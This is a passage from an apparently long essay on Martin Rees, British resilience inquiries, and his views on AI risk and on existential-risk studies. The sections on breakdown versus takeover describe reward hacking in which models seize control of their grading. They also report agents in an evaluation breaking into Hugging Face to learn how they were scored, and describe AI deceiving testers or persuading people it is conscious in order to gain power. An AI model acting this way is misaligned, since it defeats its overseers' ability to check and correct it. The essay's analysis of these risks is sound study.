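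The idea of independent scrutiny still has support. Westminster Brief's *Defence Readiness Bill* records a peer calling in July 2026 for an arm's-length body "a bit like the Climate Change Committee" to assess the government's performance. For now, the government assesses itself, publishing an annual report on how well it is carrying out its Resilience Action Plan of July 2025 (UK Government, 2026).

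### Artificial intelligence in the report and the register

The 2021 report has very little on AI. It has separate sections on climate change, solar storms and biological weapons, among other subjects, but none on AI. The committee did hold a session on AI, and the report notes that four witnesses, including Beard, saw value in international efforts to deal with the risks. Rees didn't mention AI in his speech in January 2023, six weeks after the release of ChatGPT.

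The minister, Neville-Rolfe, named AI alongside climate change as a "chronic" risk, a continuing problem that needs a different response from a sudden emergency such as a flood or a terrorist attack. The register published that August used the same classification. Its short entry on AI mentioned disinformation and damage to Britain's economic competitiveness. In 2025 the government moved chronic risks into a separate document.

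Disinformation and lost jobs fit the chronic label well enough, but a cyber-attack carried out by AI systems could be over in hours. Because AI was labelled chronic, it had no place of its own on the matrix, and officials didn't have to estimate its likelihood or describe a worst case. The register has no entry for an AI takeover, in which AI systems take control from humans against their wishes. Leaving it out avoids a likelihood estimate that nobody could defend, but also means no department has to plan for it.

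### The 2026 committee on national resilience

The Lords returned to the subject five years after the first inquiry. According to the Hazards Forum (2026), the House appointed the National Resilience Committee on 27 January 2026 and told it to report by 30 November. The committee published its findings on 16 November. Jean Coussins, a crossbencher, chaired it, and Rees was not a member.

The committee found that the government "appears complacent" and that Britain is underprepared. Most plans still dealt with a single emergency, such as a power cut or a cyber-attack, rather than several at once or one that set off another. The House of Lords had made almost the same criticism in 2021. The new committee counted dozens of strategies, frameworks and other committees set up since then with "resilience" in their titles, but most were unconnected to the rest.

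The inquiry's most striking evidence was about supplies of medicine and food. Britain's last antibiotics factory closed in 2025, and the country imports 80 per cent of the active ingredient for penicillin-type antibiotics from China. Nine retailers account for about 94.5 per cent of the food sold through supermarkets. Both are examples of the trade-off between efficiency and resilience that Rees had described in his speech, and a war or another pandemic could disrupt both supplies.

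Hostile states get much more attention in the new report than in the 2021 one. The committee thought the public had little idea how often Russia, China and Iran were attacking British computer systems or threatening undersea cables. It also reported a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, that AI was "supercharging" risks ranging from cyber-attacks to biological weapons. Rees had feared something close to this since 2003, though the new committee was more concerned with enemy governments than with lone fanatics. Martin (2026) noted in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that the report came out eight days before a major vote on a cyber security bill that the committee thought too weak.

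UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026) lists several familiar remedies: a single national strategy, regular stress tests, a legal footing for the local forums that plan for emergencies, and a preparedness booklet for every household. The full summary in the House of Lords' *Are we ready?* adds a yearly statement to Parliament by the prime minister.

The committee also wanted a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, supported by a Chief Resilience Officer with the rank of the most senior civil servants. Rees had asked for such a minister in 2023, but in addition to the independent institute. Letwin had told the first inquiry that a minister would not be enough, because nobody in that job would ever be senior enough to make the Chancellor and the prime minister spend money on something that wasn't happening rather than on something that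 was.

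## How artificial intelligence entered his list of risks

Rees left AI out of his January 2023 speech on extreme risks, although he had been writing about it for 20 years. He has long expected machines to surpass us eventually, and he might even welcome that. But he doubts that they will seize power from us in the next few decades. He is much more afraid that we will depend completely on computer networks that then break down or come under attack.

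### From the 2003 book to *On the Future*

In the 2003 book, Rees treated superintelligent computers as one of the more speculative dangers, well behind engineered viruses. In *Curtains For Us All?*, a 2017 talk for the website Edge, he recalled the book's warnings about the environment and about small groups with powerful technology, neither of which involves a machine with aims of its own.

Rees wrote more about AI in the 2010s, when programs were getting much better at learning from examples instead of following detailed instructions. In *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future* (2015), he imagined a "hyper computer" that gave its owner dominance over international finance, which he thought differed only in degree from what some hedge funds already did. He wrote that such a machine might develop a mind of its own, and that if it got into the internet, it could manipulate the rest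 of the world and might treat people as a burden.

This is a takeover scenario, and Rees did not dismiss it. He thought that disagreements about AI were mostly about the speed of change, not its direction. He put himself among the cautious, who expected the transformation to take centuries rather than decades.

In *A Christmas message from Martin Rees* (2015), a lecture he published that December, Rees expected trouble from fragile networks and biotechnology within 10 or 15 years, but left AI for the part about 2050 and beyond. He called Bostrom's *Superintelligence* "scary and scholarly", and added that some experts worried less about artificial intelligence than about natural stupidity.

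By 2017 he had got to know people at DeepMind, the London AI company that Google owns. In the Edge talk he described himself as a follower of the field and "in no sense an expert". Earlier bursts of enthusiasm for AI had faded, but he thought this one would last because companies now had a commercial reason to pay for the research. Biology still scared him more than AI and cyber-attacks. He treated those two as a single threat, an arms race between attackers and defenders that would get worse as more everyday devices went online.

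In November 2018, the year *On the Future* came out, Rees spoke in a Lords debate on AI, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate* (2018). Nearly all of his speech was about harms that were already visible or soon would be. He said that people should get reasons they can contest when an algorithm sends them to prison or refuses them a loan, even if the machine makes better decisions than humans on average. He wanted governments to tax the wealth that AI creates and spend it on many more carers for the old, the young and the sick. He contrasted the optimism of DeepMind's staff about how far AI would go with the doubts of the roboticist Rodney Brooks, without choosing between them.

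He was more definite in early 2020, when the physicist Sean Carroll interviewed him about the book for the podcast Mindscape. Carroll asked whether he worried about a powerful AI that did not share human values. Rees replied that we don't know what motives such an AI would have. He said it might act against human interests, but so might any machine, and he saw no difference in principle between this risk and the misuse of other technologies. "So I don't worry so much about that," he said.

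CSER did post an interviewer's summary that describes Rees as counting AI among the foremost existential risks. But the summary wrongly applies his fifty-fifty estimate to the survival of human beings, so it is not a careful account of his views.

### What he expected machines to find hard

Rees was calm about superintelligence partly because of how he thought machines learn. In the 2018 speech he pointed out that they need huge numbers of examples. A computer can quickly play millions of games against itself, but he thought it would have to observe people in real homes and workplaces to learn how they behave. He told Carroll that for a computer this would be like watching trees grow. He had also heard that Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, couldn't say whether a shoebox was bigger than Mount Everest. He concluded that human-level general intelligence was a long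 way off.

He was right that machines would need a great many examples, but he missed that they could get them from text. People had already written an enormous amount about how they think and behave, and a computer can read all of it far faster than it could watch anyone live. Language models learned mainly from this text, and they have no trouble with the shoebox.

Some of his other predictions were more accurate. He said in 2018 that machines would take over much computer coding, while plumbers and gardeners would be among the hardest workers to replace. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, and nobody has built a robot that can do a plumber's job. He also told Carroll that a machine might one day work through the mathematics of string theory, a proposed theory of fundamental physics that may be too difficult for any human. AI hasn't done that, but in October 2026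 OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 question about how sharply waves can focus, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

However, Rees had expected AI to master mathematics of this kind before it understood human behaviour. Chatbots that could talk sensibly about other people's feelings arrived several years before the great proofs. This affects his view of takeover, because manipulating people requires understanding them, and he had expected machines to lack that understanding for much longer.

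### Breakdown or takeover

Rees distinguished the two dangers more clearly after ChatGPT made AI a subject of everyday conversation. In a short video from late 2024, which Kundu summarised for the company Digital Science in *TL;DR Shorts*, he called the excitement about AI exaggerated. He thought we should worry less about a superintelligence taking over than about things going wrong. In 2025 he told the podcast Keen On America that he was "very skeptical" about takeover, but he thought society could collapse within "two or three days" if the networks behind electricity and the internet failed.

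| | Breakdown | Takeover |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | Networks that people rely on stop working | AI systems gain control against human wishes |
| Cause | A fault, a criminal or a hostile state | The AI's own behaviour |
| AI required | None, though AI can make it worse | AI able to defeat people who try to stop it |
| Precautions | Spare capacity, manual controls, varied suppliers | Tests of how the AI behaves, limits on its access, reliable ways to shut it down |

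AI can make a breakdown worse by giving many systems the same weakness. Suppose ten regional electricity grids each run on different software, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of a serious software failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten grids fail in the same year is

(1/100)¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰,

which is practically zero. If all ten use the same AI system and a single flaw in it would bring them all down, the chance could be as high as 1 in 100. Staff who have let a machine run a grid for years may also have forgotten how to run it themselves.

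His estimate of two or three days may be too pessimistic. When Spain and Portugal lost power for much of a day in April 2025, people mostly stayed calm, but engineers restored the supply long before his deadline, and nobody knows how people would have behaved after a week.

Rees repeated the contrast in the Lords on 4 June 2026, in a debate on an AI regulation bill. According to Parallel Parliament's *Lord Rees of Ludlow debates involving the Department for Business and Trade* (2026), he said that talk of human extinction by experts such as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI and a 2024 Nobel laureate, "may be an exaggeration". Rees was less concerned about "science fiction scenarios" of takeover than about the failure or sabotage of electricity grids, satellite navigation and the internet. He called this "the biggest scare we face in coming decades". Later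 that month he told Physics Today that his worst nightmare was either an engineered pandemic or the breakdown of those networks.

Rees told Physics Today that the potential harm from error and terror is growing as AI and biotechnology advance. He had earlier told Keen On America that the chance of a catastrophe in the next 10 or 20 years was "perhaps higher than it's ever been". He thinks AI adds to dangers he already feared, because it helps attackers and makes societies more dependent on machines.

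### The 2023 statement on extinction

In May 2023, three years before he suggested that talk of extinction might be an exaggeration, Rees signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement is one sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other large-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Tallinn and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed it. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, listed Rees under "Other Notable Figures" rather than with the AI scientists.

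One way to reconcile the signature with his scepticism is through his argument about insurance. The statement doesn't include a probability, and a person can think a disaster unlikely and still want governments to guard against it. If someone put the chance of AI killing everybody this century at only 1 per cent, the expected loss would be

0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million deaths.

That is more than five times the World Health Organization's estimate of excess deaths in the first two years of Covid-19. A sceptic with this view could honestly sign the statement.

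Rees may instead have had misuse in mind. The sentence doesn't specify how AI would cause extinction, so it covers a fanatic who uses AI to design a virus as well as a machine that takes control. Rees certainly fears such a fanatic, but he has said many times that even a terrible engineered pandemic would be most unlikely to kill everyone. Misuse therefore explains his concern about AI better than it explains the word "extinction".

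He may also have signed more to make the subject easier to discuss than to endorse a forecast. The Center for AI Safety said that people found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to show how many experts and public figures took them seriously. Rees had complained for years that societies ignore disasters that have never happened.

Or perhaps Rees was more worried in 2023 than before or afterwards. ChatGPT had been out for six months and had surprised many experts. But a brief change of mind seems unlikely, because what he said in 2020 is so close to what he said in 2024.

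The insurance reading is the most convincing because he makes the same argument about every other unlikely disaster, but it doesn't completely remove the tension. He told Carroll in 2020 that he would rather avoid the word "existential", since wiping ourselves out was relevant only to rather science-fiction-like scenarios. The statement also puts extinction from AI alongside pandemics, whereas Rees ranks engineered pandemics higher.

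Signing the 2023 sentence committed nobody to a policy. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Someone could agree with the first statement and reject the ban, perhaps because they thought nobody could enforce it, though Hinton signed both.

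### Why others expect a takeover

Hinton had appeared on Keen On America the day before Rees and put the chance that AI will wipe us out at 10 to 20 per cent. The host, Andrew Keen, took this as an admission that Hinton knew no more than anybody else. In November 2026 Hinton said at a public event in Toronto that superintelligence was closer than expected and that we don't know how to keep it under control. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, told the same audience that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Forbes Australia reported both remarks in *'Sock puppets'* (2026).

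Christiano's worry answers the question about motives that Rees left open in 2020. A company trains an AI model by setting it tasks, grading the results and adjusting the model so that whatever earned a high grade becomes more likely. Graders make mistakes, so a model can get a high grade by making bad work look good as well as by doing the work well. When this succeeds, training reinforces it, and a more capable model will find more ways to do it. The surest way to get high grades would be to control the grading and prevent people from interfering. A model that did this could be very dangerous without hating anybody or even being conscious.

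In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published that August by the evaluator METR, concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluators scored them. This is close to what Christiano's argument predicts. It is also hard to describe as the misuse of a technology, which is how Rees proposed in 2020 to think about AI. Still, a successful break-in is very far from keeping control while people try to take it back. IBTimes UK's *'Everyone Dead'* (2026), an article about former AI researchers who fear systems that improve themselves, reports that there is no evidence today's AI can seize control on its own.

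More of Rees's fellow politicians now share the fear. Lord Fairfax, a Conservative peer who had also signed the 2023 statement, secured a debate in January 2026 about keeping advanced AI under control. According to the House of Lords Library, he cited a warning from the head of MI5 about autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control". He told the House there might be only about five years to guard against the risks of superintelligence, including extinction (Parallel Parliament, 2026). By July, more than 125 British lawmakers supported ControlAI's campaign to have superintelligence recognised as a threat to national and global security, Fortune (2026) reported. ControlAI also drafted a bill to prevent the development of such systems. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it, although Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills of this type rarely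 become law.

The dangers that Rees separates are also starting to overlap. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic, warned that advanced AI could attack critical infrastructure or help someone make biological weapons, according to IBTimes UK's *Who Is Jacob Coxon?* (2026). Those are Rees's two worst fears, with AI carrying out the attack or helping someone else do it. UnHerd (2026) similarly noted that AI agents operate in the same digital systems that we can't do without. An AI seeking power would probably start with those systems, as the hyper computer did in Rees's 2015 essay.

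Some precautions make sense whichever danger is greater. If engineers can still run a grid by hand, they can keep supplying power after a software fault and disconnect an AI system that misbehaves. But spare transformers would do little against a model that has learned to deceive the people testing it. A government that accepted Rees's ranking might neglect that problem.

### Whether progress will level off

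Rees's main argument against expecting superintelligence soon is that technologies advance quickly and then slow down. He often uses aviation as an example. The first non-stop transatlantic flight was in 1919 and the first jumbo jet flew in 1969, but passengers 50 years later were still flying in much the same way. Space travel went from the first satellite to the first Moon landing in 12 years and then stalled. He told Carroll that smartphones would probably level off too, and in the 2024 video he warned against assuming that AI would keep up its present pace.

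Growth of this kind follows an S-shaped curve. If x is how capable a technology is, k its early growth rate and L the ceiling, a simple version is

dx/dt = kx(1 − x/L)

When x is 10 per cent of the ceiling, the technology improves 90 per cent as fast as it would with no ceiling, and when x is 0.1 per cent, it improves 99.9 per cent as fast. People living through the early part of the curve would find it hard to tell these cases apart, although the technology will improve another tenfold in the first case and a thousandfold in the second.

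Rees is therefore right that progress will slow at some point, but that could happen before or after machines overtake us. Aviation is not a very comforting example, because airliners stopped getting faster at about 900 kilometres an hour, much faster than any bird can fly. Chess programs were far better than any human player long before their progress slowed.

The reason for a slowdown also matters. Rees thinks that aircraft stopped changing because nobody could make money by going faster, and that human spaceflight stalled once the Americans had won the race to the Moon and cut the budget. His 2017 remark about commercial interest suggests that AI companies won't lose their motive so easily. In 2020 he wondered whether anyone would have a reason to build a machine with general, human-like intelligence, but several of the world's richest companies now say they do.

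AI was still improving two years after the video. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, the best score rose from about 5 per cent in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Further progress can barely show on that test because so few of its questions remain unsolved.

The evidence is more mixed on whether AI can improve AI, the point that matters most for a rapid takeover. Writing about the futurist Ray Kurzweil in 2015, Rees described the idea that once machines are better than people at designing machines, each generation can build a better one, and progress speeds up. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. One achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain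 and the other 2 per cent. Two newer models did better, but they had already seen the method.

These results give Rees some support, but not for long if models improve at this task as they did at mathematics. The levelling-off argument is a reason to doubt any confident date for superintelligence, including Christiano's three years, but a weak reason to be very sceptical that it will come in the next few decades.

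### Electronic descendants

Rees is not sceptical about the longer term. In the December 2015 lecture he thought it "likely that the machines will gain dominance on Earth". He argued that chemistry and metabolism limit the size and speed of biological brains, that ours may already be near the limit, and that electronic computers don't have these limits. In his view, whether human-level AI takes decades or centuries hardly matters compared with the time the sun has left, and humans will have been a brief stage between the first living things and a much longer era of machines.

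In the same lecture, Rees said that a few adventurers might have bases on Mars by 2100, and that the posthuman era might start with them. In the Edge talk he called this probable, and thought the settlers would accept high risks and perhaps one-way tickets. Mars is so hostile that they would have a strong reason to redesign themselves and their children, through genetic modification or by linking themselves to machines. Governments would probably restrict these changes on Earth, but the settlers would be out of their reach. Mind Matters' *Noted Astronomer Envisions Cyborgs on Mars* (2018) quotes his name for this process, "secular intelligent design", in which people choose their descendants' traits instead of leaving them to natural selection.

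If the settlers' descendants became fully electronic, they wouldn't need air or even gravity. In *Why AI could be our best soldier*, Rees argues that the most powerful minds will therefore develop in deep space, where there is also more room to build. These minds might be as mentally different from us as we are from slime mould, and they could spread through the galaxy.

The same reasoning shapes his view of aliens. On Earth, biological creatures will have controlled technology for only a few thousand years before machines take over, perhaps for billions. If the biological stage lasts 10,000 years and the machine stage a billion, then somebody who found a technological civilisation at a random moment in its history would have a chance of only about

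10,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 1 in 100,000

of catching it while biological creatures were still in charge. Rees thinks that if astronomers ever detect signs of intelligence, they will probably have found a machine.

Rees expects machines to dominate the Earth but is very sceptical of takeover. These views are in obvious tension, and the best explanation is timing. A takeover, as Hinton and Christiano mean it, could happen soon and against our wishes, whereas Rees imagines a change over centuries that people may have chosen, much of it far away. But in 2015 he accepted most of the takeover argument's premises, including that machines would outclass us and might not share our goals. If the change takes decades or years instead, little in his long-run view explains why we should expect it to be peaceful.

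### If the machines are conscious

On 1 August 2025 Daniel Faggella released an interview with Rees on The Trajectory, his podcast about what might come after humanity. It was part of a series on "worthy successors", minds that would deserve to take over from us. The interview's title, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside* (2025), sums up Rees's position. In Faggella's summary, Rees sees humanity as "just a stepping stone" between Darwinian life and artificial minds that build successors of their own. The real tragedy, on this view, would be failing to start that richer future, rather than losing our species.

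Consciousness here means having experiences, as a person in pain does and a thermostat presumably doesn't. Imagine two galaxies full of machines that build, calculate and talk to one another in exactly the same way. The machines in the first galaxy enjoy what they do and care about what happens to them, while those in the second experience nothing. Most people would see little value in the second galaxy. Rees had made this point in *On the Future*, where he thought a future of unconscious machines would be bleak but asked why we shouldn't welcome conscious ones.

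His argument needs three further claims: that a future is good because of the conscious lives in it; that machines could have such lives, perhaps richer and far more numerous than ours; and that being human gives us no special right to the future. Anyone who accepts all three has trouble explaining why the universe should continue to belong to humans.

In practice, as Rees admits, we may never know whether a machine is conscious. He wrote in 2015 that once robots could perceive the world as well as we do, we would have no more reason to call them zombies than to call other people that. Two years later he said that we know other people are conscious only by analogy with ourselves, and that the same would be true of AI. He also left open the possibility that consciousness is special to biological brains.

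The analogy is much stronger for people than for machines. Other people have brains like mine, which evolved in the same way, so if I have experiences, they almost certainly do too. A language model learned to talk from billions of sentences written by conscious beings. It would probably describe feelings convincingly whether it had any or not, so its words are very weak evidence either way.

Giving way to machines that felt nothing could also be a permanent mistake, because there might never be anyone to correct it. Refusing to step aside for conscious machines would delay something good, and perhaps treat them unjustly in the meantime. Rees's own timescales are a strong argument for patience, because spending 10,000 years on understanding consciousness would use less than two millionths of the time the sun has left.

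Even if we were certain the machines were conscious, we would still need to know that their lives went well and that they treated others decently, which is even harder to check than consciousness. They might be miserable, or cruel, or devote themselves to something we would find pointless. Rees touched on their welfare in 2017, when he asked whether we would have to worry about robots being bored or underemployed.

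It is also unclear why people now alive should make way for anyone. Having happier citizens doesn't give a country the right to its neighbour's land. In "The Human Prejudice", the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us. He thought the question left for any human would be which side they were on.

Rees has a partial answer, because the successors he imagines might be our own descendants. If people on Mars changed themselves a little in each generation, there might never be a moment when one side replaced the other, and most parents are happy for their children to outdo them. This argument applies less well to a machine that a company built in a few months. It also isn't obvious that anyone has to leave. If advanced machines do prefer deep space, they could have the rest of the galaxy while humans kept the Earth.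 Stepping aside would then only mean not trying to stop them, which is much easier to accept than our extinction.

The idea that conscious machines ought to inherit the world could do harm long before any of this happens. If enough people believed it, an AI system seeking power would have a good reason to persuade them that it was conscious.

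## What a cosmologist's standing did for the subject

In November 2024 a member of the House of Lords quoted Rees in a speech about AI wiping out humanity, a danger Rees thinks people may exaggerate. His name carries weight on subjects he has never worked in, and some admirers think it made the study of catastrophic risk respectable. The Lifeboat Foundation, an American non-profit, says in its profile of Rees that he was "instrumental in establishing existential risk studies as a legitimate academic field", but doesn't explain how.

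Rees's standing may have attracted press attention, protected a new field inside a university, gained access to Parliament, or given other people a name to cite. The evidence is much better for some of these effects than for others.

### Press attention

Interviewers tend to describe Rees's eminence before his arguments. Harry Lambert, who interviewed him for the *New Statesman* in 2022, wrote that the journey to Cambridge felt like a visit to "a mythical council of elders". He mentioned Isaac Newton, Trinity College's 34 Nobel laureates and two portraits of Rees, one with an apple on the desk, before telling readers that Rees's views were "disquieting". Ridley introduced Rees and Pinker as two of the world's most renowned scientists.

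Astronomy is also popular with the public. In UK Parliament's *Astronomer Royal Lord Rees of Ludlow*, a podcast interview with the Lord Speaker, Rees discussed whether aliens exist and promoted astronomy as a subject that appeals to young people. Media interest in topics like aliens may also give an astronomer the chance to warn about pandemics.

This is good evidence that journalists care about Rees's titles, but it doesn't show that the subject needed them to get attention. Bill Joy's 2000 essay attracted enormous attention, though he was a software engineer with no comparable honours. Rees's book also had an alarming title and a number that fitted easily into a headline.

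Rees's fame did not give him much control over the coverage. Newspapers applied his estimate of civilisation's chances of survival to the whole human species, and they illustrated the launch of the Cambridge centre with robots. Scientific American presented him as co-founder of an "apocalypse think tank", a label unlikely to make the subject respectable.

### Shelter inside a university

Rees helped give the field a home at Cambridge as one of the three founders of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). CSER's profile of him opens with his title of Astronomer Royal. He also co-edited a textbook with Beard and colleagues, subtitled "An Introduction to Existential Risk Studies". The subject gained a textbook and a master's degree within about 14 years of the taxi conversation that led to the centre, which is unusually fast.

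It is hard to say how much of this came from Rees's fame. A less famous professor who knew the university well might have been nearly as useful to Price and Tallinn. Having famous founders and advisers also did not bring in money quickly, since the centre waited more than two years after its launch for a research team.

Bostrom became famous too, but that did not save his Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford when it fell out with the philosophy faculty. Rees was both well known to the public and trusted by his university's committees, and that trust may do more than fame to protect a new centre.

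Rees was also connected with the Oxford Martin School, which funds research on global problems. When he spoke there, his host said he had sat on the school's advisory council since it was founded. That put him close to Bostrom's institute, but it doesn't show that he did anything for the institute.

Besides Holz's laboratory in Chicago, Physics Today describes an initiative at Stanford co-founded by Stephen Luby, a public-health physician. Luby is helping to design a bioreactor that turns waste methane into protein, which could be useful if the food supply failed.

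### Doors in Parliament

The clearest evidence of Rees's influence comes from the House of Lords, where a minister credited him with the idea for the inquiry into extreme risks. He could promote the idea from inside the House because he had a seat there, presumably as a result of his scientific career.

Even here, Rees's standing only partly explains why the House appointed the committee. It did so seven months into a pandemic, when the case for a committee was unusually easy to make. His standing got the subject a long and serious hearing, but ministers then refused his main recommendation, the independent office.

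People without a seat could also reach officials, though on a smaller scale. In July 2008 Bostrom opened a day-long seminar for policymakers. The Future of Humanity Institute's report on it, *Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), recommended that the government promote an international process for assessing biotechnologies that could help someone design weapons of mass destruction. Rees would have agreed, but the group behind the recommendation was already working on the problem four years before the Cambridge centre existed.

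His reputation also gave him platforms outside Parliament that few campaigners could get. Rees wrote *Existential Risks* for a conference of two Vatican academies, and he belongs to one of them, the Pontifical Academy of Sciences.

### A name to cite

In July 2008 Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection of essays edited by Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, with a foreword by Rees. Whoever designed the book's web page, the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), evidently expected his name to help sell the book. The page mentions his foreword in its first sentence and prints his praise ("We should welcome this fascinating and provocative book") above a line from *Nature*.

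In his *Foreword*, Rees (2008) wrote mostly about what a cosmologist knows. He observed that educated people accept that humans took billions of years to evolve but somehow imagine that we are the end of the process. He added that the Earth should stay habitable for another billion years, yet this century may be a defining moment. The book's other contributors, about 25 specialists, had to supply the evidence for that last claim. Given its contributors and publisher, the book would surely have appeared without him, though perhaps with fewer readers.

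Lord Strasburger's speech of November 2024 is a better test, because he wanted to change somebody's mind. Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, was responding to a committee report on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, Strasburger (2024) complained that only seven of the report's 259 paragraphs dealt with existential risk. The committee had put the likelihood of such a catastrophe above zero but did not expect one within three years. It hoped that concern would decline as understanding grew, but Strasburger was "not happy to rely on hope".

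He first cited a conversation with Hinton in the House as a reason to think that humans might lose control of AI. He then quoted "the Astronomer Royal" from the 2014 TED talk, on why this century is special and why we should insure against disaster, to show that even a small danger justifies spending money.

That is a fair use of Rees, because the insurance argument doesn't require him to know anything about AI. But an inattentive peer could easily have concluded that the Astronomer Royal feared an AI takeover. The talk was about catastrophes in general, and in late 2024 Rees was telling people to worry less about superintelligence. Strasburger ended by asking the minister for reassurance. When he spoke on superintelligence again fourteen months later, he repeated a joke of Hinton's from the earlier speech but didn't mention Rees.

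Rees has also influenced people through his writing. A commenter in the EA Forum discussion *Lord Martin Rees an appreciation* recalls that *Our Final Century* first got them interested in existential risk, and ranks it with the 2008 volume and an important paper by Bostrom. The commenter was helping to update the book, so they were not neutral. They blamed its neglect on "Oxford vs Cambridge founder effects", meaning roughly that a field keeps reading whatever its first members read, and many of those were at Oxford. If that is right, Rees's reputation had less influence on researchers than on the public.

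### The field without Rees

How much Rees mattered depends on what others would have done without him. Bostrom published his paper defining existential risk in 2002, a year before Rees's book, and founded his institute in 2005. Richard Posner, one of the best-known judges in the United States, published *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* in 2004. It applied cost-benefit analysis to many of the dangers on Rees's list, including particle accelerators. Posner became interested in the subject after reviewing *Oryx and Crake*, Margaret Atwood's novel about an engineered plague.

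Tallinn was already worried about AI, and willing to spend money on the problem, before he met Rees. He also helped found the Future of Life Institute in the United States with Max Tegmark. If Cambridge had turned him down, he would probably have paid for something similar elsewhere.

By 2012 the field had its main concept, an institute at Oxford, an eminent author in America and a rich donor, and none of them depended on Rees. Research on AI risk would probably look much the same today if he had worked only on cosmology. His absence would more likely have mattered in Britain and in the study of biological risks. A Cambridge centre without him might have studied little except AI, if it had opened at all, and the House of Lords might not have held its inquiry.

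Some of the findings of Rees's committee would have emerged anyway. In July 2024 the judge-led public inquiry into Covid-19 also concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic and recommended an independent statutory body for preparedness. Rees's committee had said the same about two and a half years earlier, but ministers did not use that time to create the body.

### Does a famous name persuade people?

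*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes work by Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues on the "Einstein effect", in which people from many cultures found an obscure statement more credible when it supposedly came from a scientist than from a spiritual guru. The effect doesn't depend on understanding the statement. But a guru is a weak comparison, and the result doesn't tell us whether people would find a cosmologist as credible as a virologist.

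Most research on expertise finds modest effects. *The effect of source expertise on the persuasiveness and sharing* of health information combined 16 estimates from ten papers and found that an expert source made a claim more persuasive by 0.2 standard deviations. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the average person who heard the claim from an expert was more persuaded than about 58 per cent of those who heard it from someone else, compared with 50 per cent if expertise had no effect. Results varied widely between studies, and the true average could be close to zero. A group of experts was not significantly more persuasive than a single expert.

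The experiment closest to Rees's situation is in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*. Participants read a scientist's claim and a disagreement from another person, whose expertise was either in the relevant field or unrelated to it. They rated the scientist's trustworthiness at 6.54 when the critic came from an unrelated field and 5.83 when the critic was a specialist, so the outsider's criticism carried less weight. But only participants who knew more about science made this distinction, which suggests that credentials from an unrelated field are most persuasive to the people least able to check the claims.

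None of these studies separates fame from expertise. Researchers could test this directly by showing people the same warning about engineered viruses, attributed to the Astronomer Royal, an unknown astronomer or an unknown virologist. If people took the warning much more seriously from the Astronomer Royal than from the unknown astronomer, the difference would be due to fame.

A public event can change minds about AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people at a Harvard talk and debate about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Among people with little knowledge of the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. None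 of the self-described experts raised their estimates, and 20 per cent lowered them. There was no comparison event with a less prominent speaker, so the survey can't separate the effect of the speaker's reputation from that of the arguments. The results are consistent with the idea that Rees's lectures would have had most effect on newcomers, who are his usual audience.

### The case against borrowed authority

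In his joint article with Pinker, Rees described himself as a "non-expert" on biological hazards, the danger he has warned about most. He has been just as frank about his lack of expertise in AI. Audiences may still remember his title without remembering that he said this.

*Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (2026) describes how credentials and past successes give an expert a general authority, so that audiences expect sound judgements on neighbouring subjects too. Journalists and officials often want an answer at once. An expert who admits to not knowing can suffer professionally, while a confident one gets invited back, even if the answer turns out to be wrong.

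An endorsement is good evidence only if the endorser is much more likely to support true claims than false ones. Suppose we are 10 per cent confident in some claim about viruses. A virologist endorses such claims 60 per cent of the time when they are true and 10 per cent of the time when they are false. After the virologist's endorsement, our confidence should be

0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 40 per cent.

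An eminent outsider might endorse 60 per cent of the true claims but also 50 per cent of the false ones, because outsiders find it harder to tell them apart. The same calculation then gives only a 12 per cent chance that an endorsed claim is true. These figures are invented, but great scientists have gone badly wrong outside their own fields. Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes, spent years promoting large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer, but controlled trials found no benefit.

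Rees's fifty-fifty estimate is the best example of the problem from his own career. It was a guess that people still repeat after 23 years, but hardly anyone outside the field has heard of the specialists' much lower figure from the 2022 forecasting tournament.

Deferring to specialists is not always simple, though, because skill at building AI doesn't automatically make someone an authority on whether it will kill us. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least about them were the least worried. Reading more might make them worry more, or people who find the worry silly may not bother to read about it.

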